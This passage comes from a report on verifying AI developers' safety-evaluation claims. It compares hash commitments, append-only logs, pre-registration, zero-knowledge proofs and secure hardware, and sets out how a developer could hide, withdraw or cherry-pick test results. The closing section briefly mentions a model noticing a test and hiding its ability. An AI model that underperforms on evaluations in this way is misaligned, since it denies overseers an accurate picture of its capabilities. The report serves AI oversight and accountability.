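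Many entries may also stay sealed for good. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, together 28% of the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divided the rest into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the hash and the date. This is mostly harmless for software bugs, but in a register of AI tests, marking an entry "withdrawn" would be an obvious way to hide a bad result. A reviewer should read a sample of the withdrawn files.

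Anthropic's list of what goes into each hash does not mention a random number, but the detailed description of each bug is probably too hard to guess. Entries in a register of AI tests would be easier to guess, because they would be short and use standard wording.

### Logs that reveal deleted and altered entries

If a register is just a list of hashes, a developer can delete one, and nobody can detect the deletion without an earlier copy. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and it publishes a checksum (a hash of all the data) with each version of its dashboard. As Anthropic describes it, though, the checksum doesn't link one version to the next, so readers have to compare saved copies to check that nothing was removed.

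An append-only log makes deletions much easier to catch by arranging the hashes in a tree. With eight entries, the log hashes their codes in pairs to make four new codes, hashes those in pairs to make two, and hashes the two together to make a single code called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that the fifth entry is in the tree, the log needs to supply only three other codes, which a reader can combine with the entry's own code to recalculate the root. With a million entries, the log would need to supply 20 codes.

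When the log grows, a similar short proof shows that the new tree contains every entry from the old one, in the same order. A developer that had deleted or rewritten an entry could not produce this proof. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The developer could still show one root to a regulator and a different one to the public. Independent organisations can prevent this by signing each new root and comparing what they have received.

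None of this reveals a test that the developer never entered in the tree. For example, Anthropic's ledger had no hash for about four-fifths of the 37,966 possible software flaws that Claude had flagged by November. Most were waiting for review, and Anthropic publishes the total, but nobody could have learned that they existed from the ledger alone.

### Finding tests that never entered the log

Checking the register against computing logs can expose some missing tests, especially if the developer must account for every job. This should work fairly well for big tests, such as one in which many copies of a model spend a week attacking a simulated network.

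Checking for unexplained token use works badly for finding small evaluations. A test of 400 questions that uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question needs 400,000 tokens, which is 0.04% of the total if the developer's staff use a billion tokens a day. A reviewer who tolerated 1% of unexplained use could miss 25 such tests every day. A study in which novices ask the model for help would look much like ordinary chat. The check also requires usage records, which may not exist. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers AI models, customers have to switch on request logging themselves, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

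Pre-registration exposes registered tests that the developer later drops. But a developer could first run a test secretly and register it only if the score looked good. An outside tester can prevent this by withholding its questions until the developer has registered the plan and committed to a specific model version. The developer could still practise on similar questions of its own, or decide not to test at all.

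### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model achieved its reported score, while a hash can only show that the score hasn't changed since it was hashed. The proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model evaluations. The inputs are a public set of questions and the model's secret weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The outputs are a score and a proof that one fixed set of weights achieved it.

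The early tools could handle only small models. Two of South's coauthors worked at EZKL, a company that makes one of these tools. *NanoZK* (2026) could not get EZKL's software to handle models wider than 512 on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768. A newer system, *zkGPT* by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a run of that model in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving times vary a lot between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds for the larger GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of text.

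Recent systems can handle far bigger models. *Sable* (2026) compares several of them on proving time per parameter per token. The table converts those rates into proving times for 1,000 tokens. The systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | About 390 seconds | Yes |
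| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 16 to 24 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which it uses about 17 billion per token | About 10 seconds | Yes |

Making a proof still takes much more computation than running the model. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a lower figure for FlashProve, whose proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an eight-chip server needs to read the same text. Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

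The developer also has to commit to the weights once for each model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for this step. At that rate, committing to a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 15 hours.

Proofs can now be generated quickly enough for a short written test. At FlashProve's rate, proving 150 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes on one chip. A long hacking test with 100 million tokens would take about 65 days on the same chip, and probably more, because the proving time per token rises with longer texts.

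The bigger difficulty is that the proof may cover a slightly different model from the one the developer sells. FlashProve and similar systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove. Song points out that the two versions can give different answers, especially on long texts.

Song's own system leaves the real model running as usual and checks random samples of the calculation afterwards. It took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has yet to prove that the fastest version fully hides the secret data. By default, it also accepts a response even if the provider has replaced almost half of the tokens. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly serves customers a cheaper model, but it is useless for a multiple-choice test, where changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Lowering the limit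 to a tenth of the tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still allows such a change.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster spot check, which commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to verify. In exchange, it reveals some of the weights, which the developer of a dangerous model would probably refuse to disclose.

A zero-knowledge proof depends on the software and the underlying mathematics, but it doesn't require trust in a chip maker or a reviewer. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves. If the reports of a new attack on 256-bit curves in December 2026 are right, someone who knew the attack might be able to forge proofs of this kind. Song's system uses hashes and error-correcting codes to commit to the weights.

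South and colleagues also assumed that everyone could see the questions. A developer could use a cryptographic commitment to hide them too, but readers would then know only that some model got 71% on some questions. The proof would also have to cover the grading, which is simple for multiple-choice answers and much harder when experts mark long laboratory plans.

Recomputation, in which a trusted party repeats part of the work, is sometimes an easier way to check a summary. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, also covered this method. A government institute that already has access to the model can rerun a sample of the questions, although the answers will match exactly only if it copies the software and hardware settings closely. A zero-knowledge proof is most useful when the developer won't let anyone else have the weights.

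### Running a test inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program that ran. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, although no person has judged the test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applied this to safety benchmarks and tried it on Llama 3.1. The developer supplies the weights and an auditor supplies the questions, both encrypted so that neither sees the other's secret. The audit produces a score and the chip's signed statement, which shows that the named program processed those files. Readers can inspect the program beforehand to check how it calculates the score.

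Secure hardware slows a computation far less than a zero-knowledge proof does. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip of below 7% for typical requests and close to zero for a model with 70 billion parameters. The largest models run on many chips at once, and all of those chips and the links between them need the same protection.

In return, readers have to trust the chip maker's keys, its internal software and the physical security of the machine. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze notes. That gap is serious here because the developer, whom readers want to check, may own the machine. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. Putting the machine in a building that the developer doesn't control would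 help. Intel's chips also sign their statements with P-256, the elliptic curve at the centre of December's rumours, so those signatures may need replacing.

Secure hardware can also partly solve the problem of missing tests. The auditor's questions can be made readable only inside the sealed area, and the program can be set to release a score only after an outside log has recorded the run. The developer then can't run the test ten times and report only the lowest score without the log showing the other runs. This works only for the auditor's set of questions.

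### What each method proves

A developer could commit to a test of 150 questions, log it before the first run, prove that the model got 31% and have a secure chip sign the result. None of these steps would show whether the questions came from a serious virology test or a school biology exam. Even with good questions, the testers might have made little effort to bring out the model's full ability, or the model might have noticed the test and hidden its ability. Someone who understands the danger still has to read the test and judge how the developer ran it.

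| Method | Unaltered since a date | Complete | Correctly computed | Relevant to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, from the day an outsider recorded the code | No | No | No |
| Append-only log | Yes, and it exposes deleted entries | No, it covers only tests that the developer entered | No | No |
| Log matched to computing records | Yes | Partly: it can expose large tests on recorded machines | No | No |
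| Pre-registration with a hash | Yes, for the plan | Partly: it exposes registered tests that the developer dropped | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with a dated commitment | No | Yes, for the committed model and questions, within any error the system allows | No |
| Secure hardware | Only with a dated commitment | Partly: it can record every run of a test whose questions stay sealed | Yes, if nobody has tampered with the chip | No |
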